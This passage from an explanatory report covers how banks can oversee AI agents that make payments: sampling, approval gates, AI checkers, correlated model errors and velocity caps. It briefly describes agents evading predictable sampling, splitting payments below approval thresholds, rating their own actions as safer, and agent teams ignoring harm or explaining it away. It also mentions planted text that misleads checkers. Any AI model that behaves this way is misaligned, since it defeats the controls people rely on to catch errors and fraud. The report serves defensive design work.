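Pooling results from ten checkers could cover 500 planted errors in ten weeks, though they would describe the team rather than any one checker. Pooling is also the only practical way to measure drift. Splitting one checker's 50 results into mornings and afternoons leaves 25 in each half, which is too few to detect anything but a very large decline.

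The estimate probably overstates the share of real errors the checker catches. Planting one error a day raises the error rate from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 270, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. A changed digit is also easier to catch than a forged invoice that matches a forged email, so the bank should report each type of error separately. It also needs to measure the share of correct payments the checker rejects, because a checker could catch every planted error by rejecting every payment.

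### Remedies

Planting errors might improve checking as well as measure it, but measurement is the safer reason to plant them. Becker and colleagues had students search for two letters and planted one of them more often than the other. In one experiment, detection of the frequently planted letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. A bank that plants only altered account numbers may therefore do little to improve detection of duplicate invoices. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen.

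Short bursts of practice look more promising. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners were better at spotting weapons during a session full of them, and stayed better when weapons became rare again. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies in one set of experiments, only such bursts, with feedback, raised detection. They also produced more false alarms, but those do little harm in payment checking. A bank could start each shift with ten minutes of practice payments, half of them wrong.

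Rotating checkers addresses tiredness but not the rarity of incorrect payments, because the next checker faces the same 599 correct ones. Rotation also shows how much staff time the control needs. If nobody spends more than four hours a day on approvals, one person can handle 320 payments a day at 45 seconds each, or 80 at three minutes each.

A cap on queue length can reduce the time pressure on checkers. The gate might show each checker no more than 20 payments at once and send the rest to colleagues or make them wait. Some suppliers will then be paid late, but the bank will see from the delays that it is short of checkers. Without a cap, a checker might rush through a queue of 300, which would hide the shortage.

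IMDA suggests requiring a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. This could work for a few payments a day, but writing one-minute explanations for 600 payments would take ten hours, and people would soon paste in "checked, OK". The form should ask for a fact that the checker can get only by looking, such as the name of the person who confirmed a new account number.

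The most direct remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. The consultancy Deloitte warns of rubber-stamping in banks' high-volume workflows and argues that putting a person at every step of an agent's work may be counterproductive. IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and recommends reserving approval for significant checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

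Even a tired checker catches some errors, and a bank that removes an approval loses that protection. Suppose the checker with 600 payments a day catches 70% of the 1.2 errors in them and misses 0.36. The bank then stops requiring approval for 400 payments, which gives the checker two and a quarter minutes for each of the other 200. If the bank chose well and the 400 contain only 0.2 errors a day, the checker has to catch at least 84% of the remaining errors to keep the total missed from rising. That seems achievable with three times as long for each payment. If the errors are spread evenly, though, the 400 contain 0.8 a day, so the bank would miss more errors than before even if the checker caught every one in the other 200.

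So the argument depends on whether the bank can predict where the errors will be and how much each would cost. Twenty wrong payments of $40 may matter less than one of $18,400. A bank with a year of recorded errors can make a reasonable guess about honest mistakes. Fraud is harder to predict, because a thief who learns which kinds of payments nobody opens will send that kind.

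## Approval before execution or sampling afterwards

In post-execution sampling, actions run without approval, and a human reviewer later checks a chosen share of them. Auditors call this a detective control because it finds wrong actions, while approval is a preventive control because it stops them. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), emphasizes preventive controls. That is a sensible default, but sampling costs far less and, for some actions, protects the bank nearly as well.

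### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, a Citigroup employee credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A second employee checked the entry before it went through at the start of the next business day and also missed the error, according to Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times. Ninety minutes after the entry posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later and reported it to the Federal Reserve and the OCC as a "near miss", according to CNBC's *Another ‘near miss’* (2025).

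Citigroup said its $81 trillion error had no impact on the bank or the client, even though the amount was about 90,000 times the principal that Citibank accidentally sent to Revlon's lenders in 2020. A spokesperson quoted in *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025) said the error was between two of Citigroup's own ledger accounts. Staff could therefore reverse it without anyone else's cooperation. Quick discovery didn't help in the Revlon case because the lenders already had the money.

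The 90-minute detection time is weak evidence of how fast a bank finds ordinary errors, because an $81 trillion entry distorts every balance it affects, while a second $18,400 payment to a cleaning contractor looks like a regular monthly payment. Citigroup's spokesperson also said other preventive controls would have stopped any money from leaving the bank, so Citigroup wasn't relying on detection alone.

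### When sampling can replace approval

Sampling can replace approval if the bank can undo the action, the loss grows slowly until somebody finds the error, and the error shows in the record. A mistaken $12 fee refund usually meets all three conditions, and four a day cost $240 over a five-day week. But a wrong account number in a supplier's record can cost $32,000 with the first Friday payment, and emailing a year of statements to a stranger does harm immediately.

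Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge the result of an agent's action than the proposal. They would let the agent act first, give the user an undo function, and limit the possible damage when an action can't be undone. They use bank access as their example of what a user might refuse to give an agent on those terms.

Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025), a design for an AI-operated command line, proposes that each outside system state how long its action remains reversible, and that a chain of actions take the earliest deadline. If an agent books a courier that staff can cancel until 6 p.m. and queues a payment that they can cancel until 4 p.m., a reviewer has until 4 p.m. to catch a mistake while staff can still cancel both.

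The record can hide an error if the system reports success for the wrong action. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this with edits to code. When an edit specified its target by line number and the file had shifted by one line, it silently corrupted the file 99.1% of the time. Edits that quoted the exact text they were replacing either worked or failed visibly. An agent that updates "row 412" of a supplier spreadsheet could make the same mistake after a clerk inserts a row, and the log would show a successful update. If the agent has to state the supplier's ID and the old value, software can refuse the change when they don't match the row.

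Such checks take milliseconds, so a bank can run them on every action even if people review only a few. They can't detect whether the agent chose the right supplier, so people check that in the sample they review.

Long before AI agents existed, US agencies paid some invoices first and checked them later. GAO's *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) describes "fast pay", which let an agency pay an invoice of up to $25,000 before confirming that the goods had arrived. The supplier had to have a good continuing relationship with the agency and agree to correct or replace anything unsatisfactory, and distance had to make earlier confirmation impractical. For invoices under $2,500, the agency could later check just a sample. These conditions made errors easier to reverse, because a supplier that wants next year's contract will probably return an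 overpayment, but they don't help when a thief has changed the supplier's account number.

### How long an error goes unnoticed

If a reviewer examines a random share *s* of actions and recognizes every error, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad actions is:

P(catch at least one) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

Each bad action escapes the sample with probability 1 − s, so all of them escape with probability (1 − s)^k. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, gets 0.2% of them wrong, and a reviewer samples 5%. That makes four errors and 100 reviews a day:

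P = 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

mean wait = 1 / 0.185 ≈ 5.4 days

By the end of an average wait, the agent has made about 22 errors and the reviewer has usually seen one of them. The reviewer has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding no errors in the first 11 days.

Reviewers miss some errors. If the reviewer recognizes a share *c* of the errors in the sample, *s* becomes *s × c*. When *c* is 70%, the daily chance falls to 1 − 0.965⁴ = 13.3%, and the mean wait rises to 7.5 days.

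| Share sampled | Staff time a day, at three minutes each | Mean wait, perfect reviewer | Mean wait, 70% catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 hour | 25 days | 36 days |
| 5% | 5 hours | 5.4 days | 7.5 days |
| 20% | 20 hours | 1.7 days | 2.2 days |
| 50% | 50 hours | 1.1 days | 1.2 days |

The last column assumes that the reviewer misses errors at random. A larger sample doesn't help if the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as an error. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A bank should therefore write down its definition of an error before the review begins.

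Sampling is much better at catching repeated errors than isolated ones. If an agent pays 400 credit notes as though they were invoices, a 5% sample has less than one chance in 100 million of missing them all, whereas it has a 95% chance of missing a single bad wire. Limiting the size of each action also makes sampling more useful against fraud. If an attacker needs 40 small thefts to steal a worthwhile amount, there is an 87% chance that at least one will be sampled.

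When staff find an error in a sample, they should find its cause and search all the agent's recent actions for the same problem, because the sample will have missed most of the other cases.

### The break-even error rate

Approval is worth its cost when the loss it prevents exceeds the cost of the checker's time and the delay. The error rate at which the two are equal is:

break-even error rate = (review cost + delay cost) / (catch rate × preventable loss)

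The preventable loss is the part of a loss that the bank could not recover by finding the error later. Suppose a three-minute review costs $3, the delay costs 50 cents, and the checker catches 70% of errors.

| Wrong action | Preventable loss | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $12 refund to the wrong customer | $12 | 42% |
| $18,400 paid twice to a supplier that returns it | $200 in staff time | 2.5% |
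| $18,400 sent to a thief by instant payment | $18,400 | 0.027%, or about 1 in 3,700 |

At the agent's 0.2% error rate, approval is justified only for the action in the last row. The two supplier payments are for the same amount, but their break-even rates differ by a factor of about 90 because the bank can recover only one of them.

The bank doesn't know beforehand which kind of error a payment contains, so it has to use the average preventable loss. If one wrong payment in ten goes to a thief and the rest go to suppliers that return the money, the average is $2,020 and the break-even rate is 0.25%, so approval costs slightly more than it saves. If one in five goes to a thief, the break-even rate falls to 0.13% and approval saves more than it costs. The decision can therefore depend on the share of wrong payments that go to thieves, which a bank will probably know less accurately than anything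 else in the formula.

The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming used a simpler version for factory parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his rule that, under certain assumptions, inspecting either everything or nothing costs least. In one of its examples, a department store spends 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. The store's error rate is 0.1%, above the break-even rate of 0.05%, so it should check every transaction.

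Under Deming's rule, checking a 5% sample is never the cheapest way to catch errors. A bank checks the sample to find out whether the error rate still matches its estimate. This matters because the rule depends on a stable error rate, and an agent's rate can jump after a model update or when a large supplier changes its invoice layout.

GAO's test for federal agencies compared the cost of examining every payment with the cost of examining a sample plus the expected losses from errors outside it. In *Payment Processing* (2003), GAO refused a request from the Defense Department's payment service to sample contract payments of up to $500,000. The service processed about $7.2 billion in such payments a month. Its staff had found errors in 13.4% of the payments they reviewed, but GAO couldn't tell how they had chosen those payments, so the figure didn't support the $4.2 million in annual savings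 that the service predicted. GAO also objected that the number of available reviewers seemed to have determined the threshold and the sample size. A bank could easily make the same mistake by choosing a 5% sample because that is all its one reviewer can check.

### Choosing which actions to review

If a bank samples actions uniformly, most of the actions it reviews are very unlikely to be wrong. In stratified sampling, the bank divides actions into groups and samples each group at its own rate. If it samples riskier groups at higher rates, the sample is also risk-weighted.

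Suppose 100 of the 2,000 daily actions involve customers whose details changed recently, and those 100 contain two of the four errors. The reviewer still checks 100 actions a day, but takes 60 from this group and 40 from the other 1,900. The daily chance of catching at least one error rises from 18.5% to about 85%, assuming the reviewer spots every error in the actions checked.

If the bank has guessed wrong and all four errors are among the 1,900, the chance of finding at least one on a given day is only 8%, and the mean wait is about 12 days. But if it had spent all 100 reviews on the risky group, it would never find them. Some reviews therefore have to be drawn at random from all the actions that run without approval. GAO required this when agencies combined sampling with fast pay. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework mentions monitoring both average performance and rare events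 that could cause material harm. A bank needs random reviews to monitor average performance and risk-weighted reviews to monitor the rare events.

The random part also lets the bank estimate the total number of errors, provided that it corrects for the different sampling rates:

estimated errors = sum over groups of (errors found × actions in group / actions reviewed)

Suppose that after 20 days the reviewer has found 24 errors in the risky group and one in the larger group. Each error found in the risky group represents fewer than two actual errors, while the one found in the larger group represents about 47. The estimated total is roughly 88 errors, more than half of them in the larger group, which had looked safe. The estimate for that group is very rough because it is based on one error, so the bank should collect several more weeks of results before changing its sampling rates.

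The agent must not be able to predict which actions a reviewer will see. If it can, its bad actions could all fall outside the sample, and reviewers would catch none of them, however many there are. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. An attacker who controls the agent through planted text could have it look up the sampling rule. Developers who keep adjusting the agent to reduce the errors reviewers find may also improve only the kinds of action that get reviewed.

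Separate software should randomly decide whether to review each action after it has taken effect, and the agent shouldn't have access to these decisions. Reviewing every twentieth action, or only Monday's, is too predictable. The gate should also store the evidence when the action happens, so that the agent can't alter the record once it learns of a review.

### Delayed release

With delayed release, the gate holds an action for a fixed time and then executes it unless somebody cancels it. Even an instant payment can therefore be stopped until the hold ends. Because an action goes ahead if nobody looks at it, delayed release isn't approval. It can strengthen tier 1 but can't replace the checkers in tiers 2 and 3.

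Delayed release is most useful against repeated errors. If the 400 credit notes are waiting in the queue, a reviewer who samples 5% will almost certainly open one, and can cancel them all before any money leaves. Delayed release helps much less with four unrelated errors, because finding one doesn't reveal the other three. The bank can improve its chances of catching them by notifying the people affected, as it does when a supplier's account number changes.

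The hold has to last longer than it takes to notice a problem and act on it. A one-hour hold would have ended before anyone at Citigroup noticed the $81 trillion entry. A hold also helps only if someone reviews the entry during it. Citigroup's second employee cleared the entry for processing the next morning, and apparently nobody rechecked it in the meantime. The bank should assign someone to review the queue and set each hold to end while that person is on duty.

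Any reviewer should be able to cancel an action alone, but releasing it before its hold ends should require a checker's approval, because a thief will say that the payment is urgent. The agent should not be able to shorten a hold.

### Live monitoring

In a human-on-the-loop arrangement, a person watches the agent work and can stop it. The OCC's framework describes this as active monitoring with the authority and "practical ability to intervene". That ability depends on how fast the agent acts compared with how fast the monitor can respond. If an agent spreads 2,000 actions over an eight-hour day and the monitor needs five minutes to notice a problem and stop it, about 21 more actions go through. That may be tolerable for fee refunds. But if the agent releases 300 instant payments in a few seconds, they all go through before the monitor can respond. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*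 (2026) calls contact with a person after an irreversible action "notification rather than control".

A stop button must block the agent's calls at the approval gate, because an agent that has misunderstood its task may also misunderstand an instruction to stop. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight requires a way to withdraw the agent's permission partway through a task and a component that can block its next call. Stopping midway can leave a task half done, for example with a payment sent but not recorded in the ledger. Patil and colleagues suggest letting users require that a task either finish completely or return to its starting point. A bank can restore its own records this way, but it can't reverse a final payment.

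Monitoring an agent live also seems to take different skills from reviewing its work afterwards. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI models on both in a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issued refunds and adjusted stock. In the review test, a model replaced one step of a failed task, and the researchers reran the task to see whether the change helped. In the live test, a model saw each irreversible action before it happened and could replace one, without knowing whether the task would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower live on the same tasks.

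Live monitoring was harder by design, because the models reviewing afterwards knew that something had gone wrong. A reviewer of yesterday's sample has a similar advantage when a customer has already complained. The subjects were AI models, and people may perform differently. Still, a bank shouldn't assume that its best investigator will be its best monitor. It can test this by planting errors in a simulated live run and measuring how many actions go through before the monitor stops the agent.

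## Whether an AI system can be the checker

An AI system can read an invoice, compare it with the contract and return "approve" or "reject" within seconds. Whether a bank should count that as a second approval depends on whether the rules allow it, whether the system catches enough errors, and whether it catches the errors that the maker missed. The last two conditions differ because a system can do well on a general test and still miss the same errors as the agent whose payments it checks.

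### Rules and supervisors' statements

Data-protection law is fairly clear that approval by an AI checker doesn't satisfy any right a customer has to human review of a decision, such as the closing of an account. Supplier payments rarely raise that issue, so a company and its bank should start with the security procedure they agreed to. If it requires two named employees, an AI checker doesn't count as one of them.

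Supervisors have begun to comment on AI checkers. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, opened a consultation on *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB describes firms using one AI system to oversee others, which it calls "AI as a judge". The FSB is stricter about agents that execute transactions, especially with customers' money, and recommends human approval or dual authorization above a threshold value. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* notes that the proposed practices are not binding.

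Read literally, "human approval or dual authorization" might let two AI systems release a large payment together. A bank would be unwise to rely on that reading, because the FSB is much stricter about payments than about other uses. The OCC's examiner framework is softer, but it also suggests that uses with higher consequences may warrant "more direct human oversight" and "more independent validation". An AI checker might supply the validation but not the human oversight.

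*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB consider retaining overall accountability more important than having a person approve each action. Accountability is harder to retain with an AI checker, which has no bonus or job to lose. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a "responsibility gap" when an AI system causes harm. It also cites research in which holding people accountable for their accuracy or overall performance reduced automation bias. So accountability seems to improve the checking as well as settle who takes the blame.

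A bank can name an employee who sets the AI checker's limits, reviews its record and answers for its approvals, but that employee will never have looked at most of the payments. Contracts with vendors also matter, because if one vendor's agent prepares a payment to a thief and another vendor's system approves it, each vendor can blame the other. Anita Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now in development assume a single agent, while companies increasingly combine agents from several vendors.

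### What an AI checker does well

An AI checker doesn't get tired. It can give the six-hundredth payment of the day as much computing time as the first, and it can check all 2,000 of an agent's daily actions. It is also cheap. Suppose an AI check costs 5 cents, causes no delay and catches half of the agent's errors. If the average wrong payment costs the bank $200 that it can't recover, the check pays for itself once the agent gets more than 0.05% of payments wrong. On the same payments, a $3 human review broke even at an error rate of 2.5%. So an AI checker may be most valuable for tier 0 and tier 1 actions, which no person looks at before they take effect.

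An AI checker is not always consistent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that language models can lose track of long tasks and react to small changes in wording. An AI checker might therefore make different decisions on two invoices for the same work because the suppliers phrased them differently.

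Catch rates also vary widely with the task. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most human testers had let through. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had AI models review 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. The best arrangement found about 40% of the errors in a typical review. A dangerous command is much easier to recognize on reading than a missing step in a tutorial. Similarly, an altered account number is easier to catch than an invoice for work that the contractor only half finished, provided the checker has the correct number to compare it with.

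### Missing the same errors

Suppose the agent preparing payments fails to recognize a share *p* of bad invoices, and an AI checker fails to recognize a share *q*. The correlation *r* measures how far they miss the same ones. The bank pays a bad invoice when both miss it:

P(both miss) = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

The first term is the joint miss rate if the two systems err independently, and the second is the extra risk from shared blind spots. The table shows what happens when each system misses 5%.

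| Correlation *r* | Bad invoices that both miss | Share of the agent's misses that the checker also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

If the agent's misses and the checker's have a correlation of 0.5, a checker that catches 95% of all bad invoices catches fewer than half of those the agent missed. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 95%, but the bank needs to know what share of the agent's misses the checker catches.

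Reducing the correlation can also prevent more joint misses than improving the checker. At a correlation of 0.5, halving the checker's miss rate to 2.5% lowers joint misses from 2.6% to 1.8%, while halving the correlation to 0.25 lowers them to 1.4%.

### How correlated the models are

Several studies have found that language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that adjusts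 for accuracy.

A Google model and a model from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. A bank that buys its maker and checker from different vendors could therefore get two models that are nearly the same.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation used in the formula. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. With miss rates of 8%, this implies a second model would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes. A majority vote of all three was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone.

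Changing the provider made little difference. Across six leading models, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

These correlations may overstate the problem for payments, where a check such as whether two account numbers match has a definite answer. People can reasonably disagree about which of two responses is better, so three good judges can all be marked wrong on a case whose official answer is debatable.

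Pairing a leading model with a small open-weight one, whose trained parameters anyone can download, lowered the correlation to 0.07. By the formula, both models in such a pair would be wrong in 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so the small model would wrongly dispute about 30% of all cases, which is far too many payments to send to a person.

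A low average correlation can also hide a shared weakness. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers so that errors fell where judges with a similar bias already favored the wrong response. The correlation between the judges' votes dropped from 0.22 to 0.07, which looked like greater independence, but their majority decisions became less reliable. A bank should therefore measure joint misses separately for duplicates, forged invoices and planted instructions.

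A different type of model doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two purpose-built decision models as graders and found that they made mistakes in the same places as language models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason longer.

The best evidence for diversification comes from Song. One review by the model that wrote the material, in a fresh session, plus one by another developer's model found 56.7% of the planted errors. Two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the outside model was also a strong reviewer, and using it twice did nearly as well as mixing the two, with a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. A cheap outside model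 showed no advantage over the original.

Song's results also depended on the material. The original model did best on code, but on tutorials every arrangement with an outside model scored higher than every arrangement without one. Invoices and contracts are probably closer to tutorials than to code. Even the mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3.

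### A model that judges its own work

The simplest AI checker is the agent itself, instructed to review the payment it has just prepared. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rate an action as safer and more correct when it appears in the conversation as their own than when they judge the same action in a new session. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just produced, and much weaker or absent for actions produced by another model or a person. A developer who tests such a checker on pre-written examples will therefore tend to overestimate how reliable it is.

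Other researchers are more skeptical that models favor their own work. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that earlier measurements confused bias with quality, since a strong model that prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. This objection applies less to Khullar and colleagues, who changed only how the same action was presented. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias when models revised their drafts against instructions that a program could verify.

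The results are reasonably consistent if the bias mainly affects matters of judgment. A bank should then start a new session for every check and ask narrow questions, such as whether the invoice price matches the contract, rather than asking whether the payment looks acceptable. A new session reduces the bias, but a model that misread the contract the first time may well misread it again.

### Reviews that nobody takes responsibility for

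Having several agents check one another may not be safer than having one check alone. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents can behave less safely than one agent using the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) later investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They had to catch nearly all cases and keep costs down, but couldn't fully do both. Either a single agent did the work alone, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But in a second task, building a news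 recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A bank therefore can't predict a team's behavior from a single agent's behavior or from the team's results on another task.

Much of the sepsis gap came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams tested the finished software less often. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. Differences in testing the software, noticing harm and fixing it accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but they explained the recommender results less well.

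The researchers also tried something close to maker-checker, in which no agent could finish its part until a reviewer approved it. They tested dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everything, then repeated all three arrangements with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions reliably closed the gap, and neither did a group chat.

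Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the system, helped more, but the effect varied across models. The most reliable remedy combined the lead with a written safety specification from the manager, though it closed only part of the gap for one model on the recommender task.

All the agents were Claude models, and none handled payments. The tasks also forced a choice between two goals, whereas a payment check usually has a right answer. Still, the failed reviews suggest that a bank should not give one agent the account number, another the amount and a third the contract, and assume that somebody has checked the payment. A better approach is to give one checker responsibility for the whole payment run and a written list of what must be true before the run goes out. Like any checker, it should be able to stop payments but not correct them.

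### Human checkers share errors with the maker too

Supporters of AI checkers can fairly reply that people aren't independent either. All three people who handled Citibank's Revlon payment misunderstood the same field, and radiologists often followed wrong suggestions that they believed came from an AI system.

Under the formula, this reply succeeds if the human checker catches enough of the bad invoices that the agent misses. Suppose the agent misses 5% of bad invoices and the person catches 70% of those. The bank then pays 1.5% of bad invoices, compared with 2.6% for the AI checker that misses only 5% overall but has a correlation of 0.5 with the agent. The person does better despite being less accurate overall, because their judgment is independent of the agent's. But if the person trusts the agent's summary and catches only 40% of what it missed, the bank pays 3%, and the AI checker is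 better. The two are equal when the person catches 47.5%.

Good measurements of whether AI systems or people catch more of a payment agent's errors seem to be scarce, but a bank can make its own. It can collect bad invoices that its agent has missed, mix them with correct ones, and give the same set to its human checkers and the AI system. The results will probably differ by type of error. White text on a white page, which a person wouldn't see, can mislead an AI checker that reads the same file as the agent. A tired person, though, may overlook a duplicate invoice that software would find every time.

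### Four designs

Fixed rules should come before a model's judgment. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks ways of checking an agent's work, with exact tests at the top, and recommends using a different model if a model must be the judge. In a public collection of 50 automated coding routines, 70% relied mainly on exact tests or fixed rules, and 22% on a model's judgment. Programmers have an advantage because they can run code to see whether it works, but many facts about a payment are just as exact. Software can check without a language model whether the account number matches the supplier record or whether the bank has already paid the invoice, but fixed rules can't settle whether "substantially complete" on a site report means that the contractor has earned the full $18,400.

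For such questions, a bank could use a different model as the checker, with separately fetched evidence. The gate would give it the contract, the purchase order and the site report, but not the agent's summary. The separate evidence probably matters more than the different model, because any model given only a forged invoice has no other account number to compare with the forged one.

A safer arrangement lets the AI checker reject a payment or send it to a person with a question, but never approve it. Planted text might then delay a good payment, but it couldn't release a bad one. If the system wrongly flags 3% of 600 correct payments a day, a person spends 54 minutes reviewing the 18 false alarms, at three minutes each. The bank must still have a person approve the payments that the system doesn't flag, because paying them automatically would let the system approve payments by not flagging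 them.

An AI system can prepare the case for a human checker by finding the relevant contract clause, marking discrepancies and listing what it couldn't confirm. The main danger is that it leaves out a document and the checker doesn't notice. The approval gate should therefore always show a fixed set of documents, which the AI system can add to but not remove from.

| Design | Who gives the approval | What planted text could do | Where it fits |
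|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Nobody, since the rules only block | Very little | Every tier, before any other check |
| Different model, separate evidence | The AI checker | Release a bad payment, if the model still reads the invoice | An extra check in tiers 0 and 1 |
| Reject or escalate only | A person | Delay a good payment | Tiers 2 and 3 |
| Prepare the case | A person | Mislead the person | Tiers 2 and 3 |

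Suppose two people must approve a $250,000 wire and each independently catches 70% of the agent's misses, so 9% get past both. Replacing one person with the AI checker from the example, which repeats 52.5% of the agent's misses, raises that to about 16%. Adding the AI checker and keeping both people lowers it to about 5%, as long as neither person checks less carefully because the AI system has already reviewed the wire.

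## Cumulative limits, velocity caps and circuit breakers

A limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. If an agent may pay up to $10,000 without approval and can send 200 payments an hour, it can move $2 million an hour without anyone reviewing any of them. A clerk with the same limit who enters 60 payments a day can move at most $600,000 a day. Typing speed limits the clerk's total without a written rule, and using an agent removes that limit.

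A bank can use a velocity cap to limit the number or total value of an agent's actions within a time window. It can also add a circuit breaker, a rule that halts the agent automatically when a measured condition is met. The approval gate should enforce both so the agent can't reset its own counters.

### How payments end up under the limit

An attacker who knows the threshold for a second approval will keep each transfer below it. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes an attacker who sends five transfers of $4,800 to one account within half an hour. Each is below the $5,000 threshold, but they total $24,000. Investigators call this structuring. *FinVault* (2026), a set of safety tests for financial agents, includes a case where the agent splits a large remittance to avoid anti-money-laundering reports.

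An agent can also split payments even when no one is trying to steal. If its task is to pay invoices on time, and payments above $10,000 wait hours for a checker, two payments of $9,200 will settle an $18,400 invoice sooner than a single payment would.

People split transactions too, often for good reasons. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), an enforcement decision, describes how Citigroup staff split a share order in May 2018 because the exchange rejected single orders above €20 million. The firm lost $2.7 million after the matching sale failed, and its own review concluded that software should have split the order.

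A running total catches breaches of a cumulative limit, whatever the motive. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent limited to $100 a purchase and $250 a day. If it makes three $90 purchases in a day, each one passes, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit. A check applied to each purchase separately cannot catch this, however accurate it is.

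### Counting over time

The simplest cap is a rolling-window sum. With a limit of $40,000 an hour, the gate handles each new payment in three steps.

1. It drops payments more than 60 minutes old from its list.
2. It adds up the remaining amounts and the new payment.
3. If the total is $40,000 or less, it adds the new payment to the list and sends it. Otherwise it holds the payment.

A daily limit has to apply over a rolling 24-hour window. If the total reset at midnight, an agent could spend the full limit at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later.

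A rolling limit still lets the full $40,000 leave in the first second. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, a design for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, warns that a burst can use up the rest of a day's budget within seconds. A token bucket, which is an allowance that refills steadily up to a maximum, prevents this. Each payment is deducted from the allowance, and the gate holds any payment larger than what remains.

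most that can leave in *t* hours = maximum allowance + hourly refill × *t*

If a token bucket holds at most $10,000 and refills at $30,000 an hour, at most $40,000 can leave in any hour and at most $10,000 at once. But a legitimate batch above $10,000 has to be sent gradually. A bank could use a token bucket to control bursts and rolling sums to limit totals over days and weeks.

The gate needs several of these counters. One per payee catches split invoices, and one per customer protects an account that several agents can draw on. One per agent limits an agent that repeats a mistake, and one for the whole fleet limits a mistake that all the agents share. A payment should go out only if it fits under every limit. Wang's design instead allows a payment if any one of the agent's policies permits it. That suits permissions such as "pay this supplier up to $100", but a fleet cap added as another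 policy couldn't block a payment that one of the other policies permits.

A payee counter works only if the gate can identify payments to the same payee. Kurady and colleagues point out that aliases and multiple accounts make the total wrong even when the records are complete. A thief with five account numbers gets five payee limits, although the agent and fleet counters can partly compensate. Separate currency limits cause a similar problem. Wang keeps a limit for each asset and doesn't convert between them, so an agent with limits of $40,000 and €40,000 can spend both.

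### Reserving an amount first

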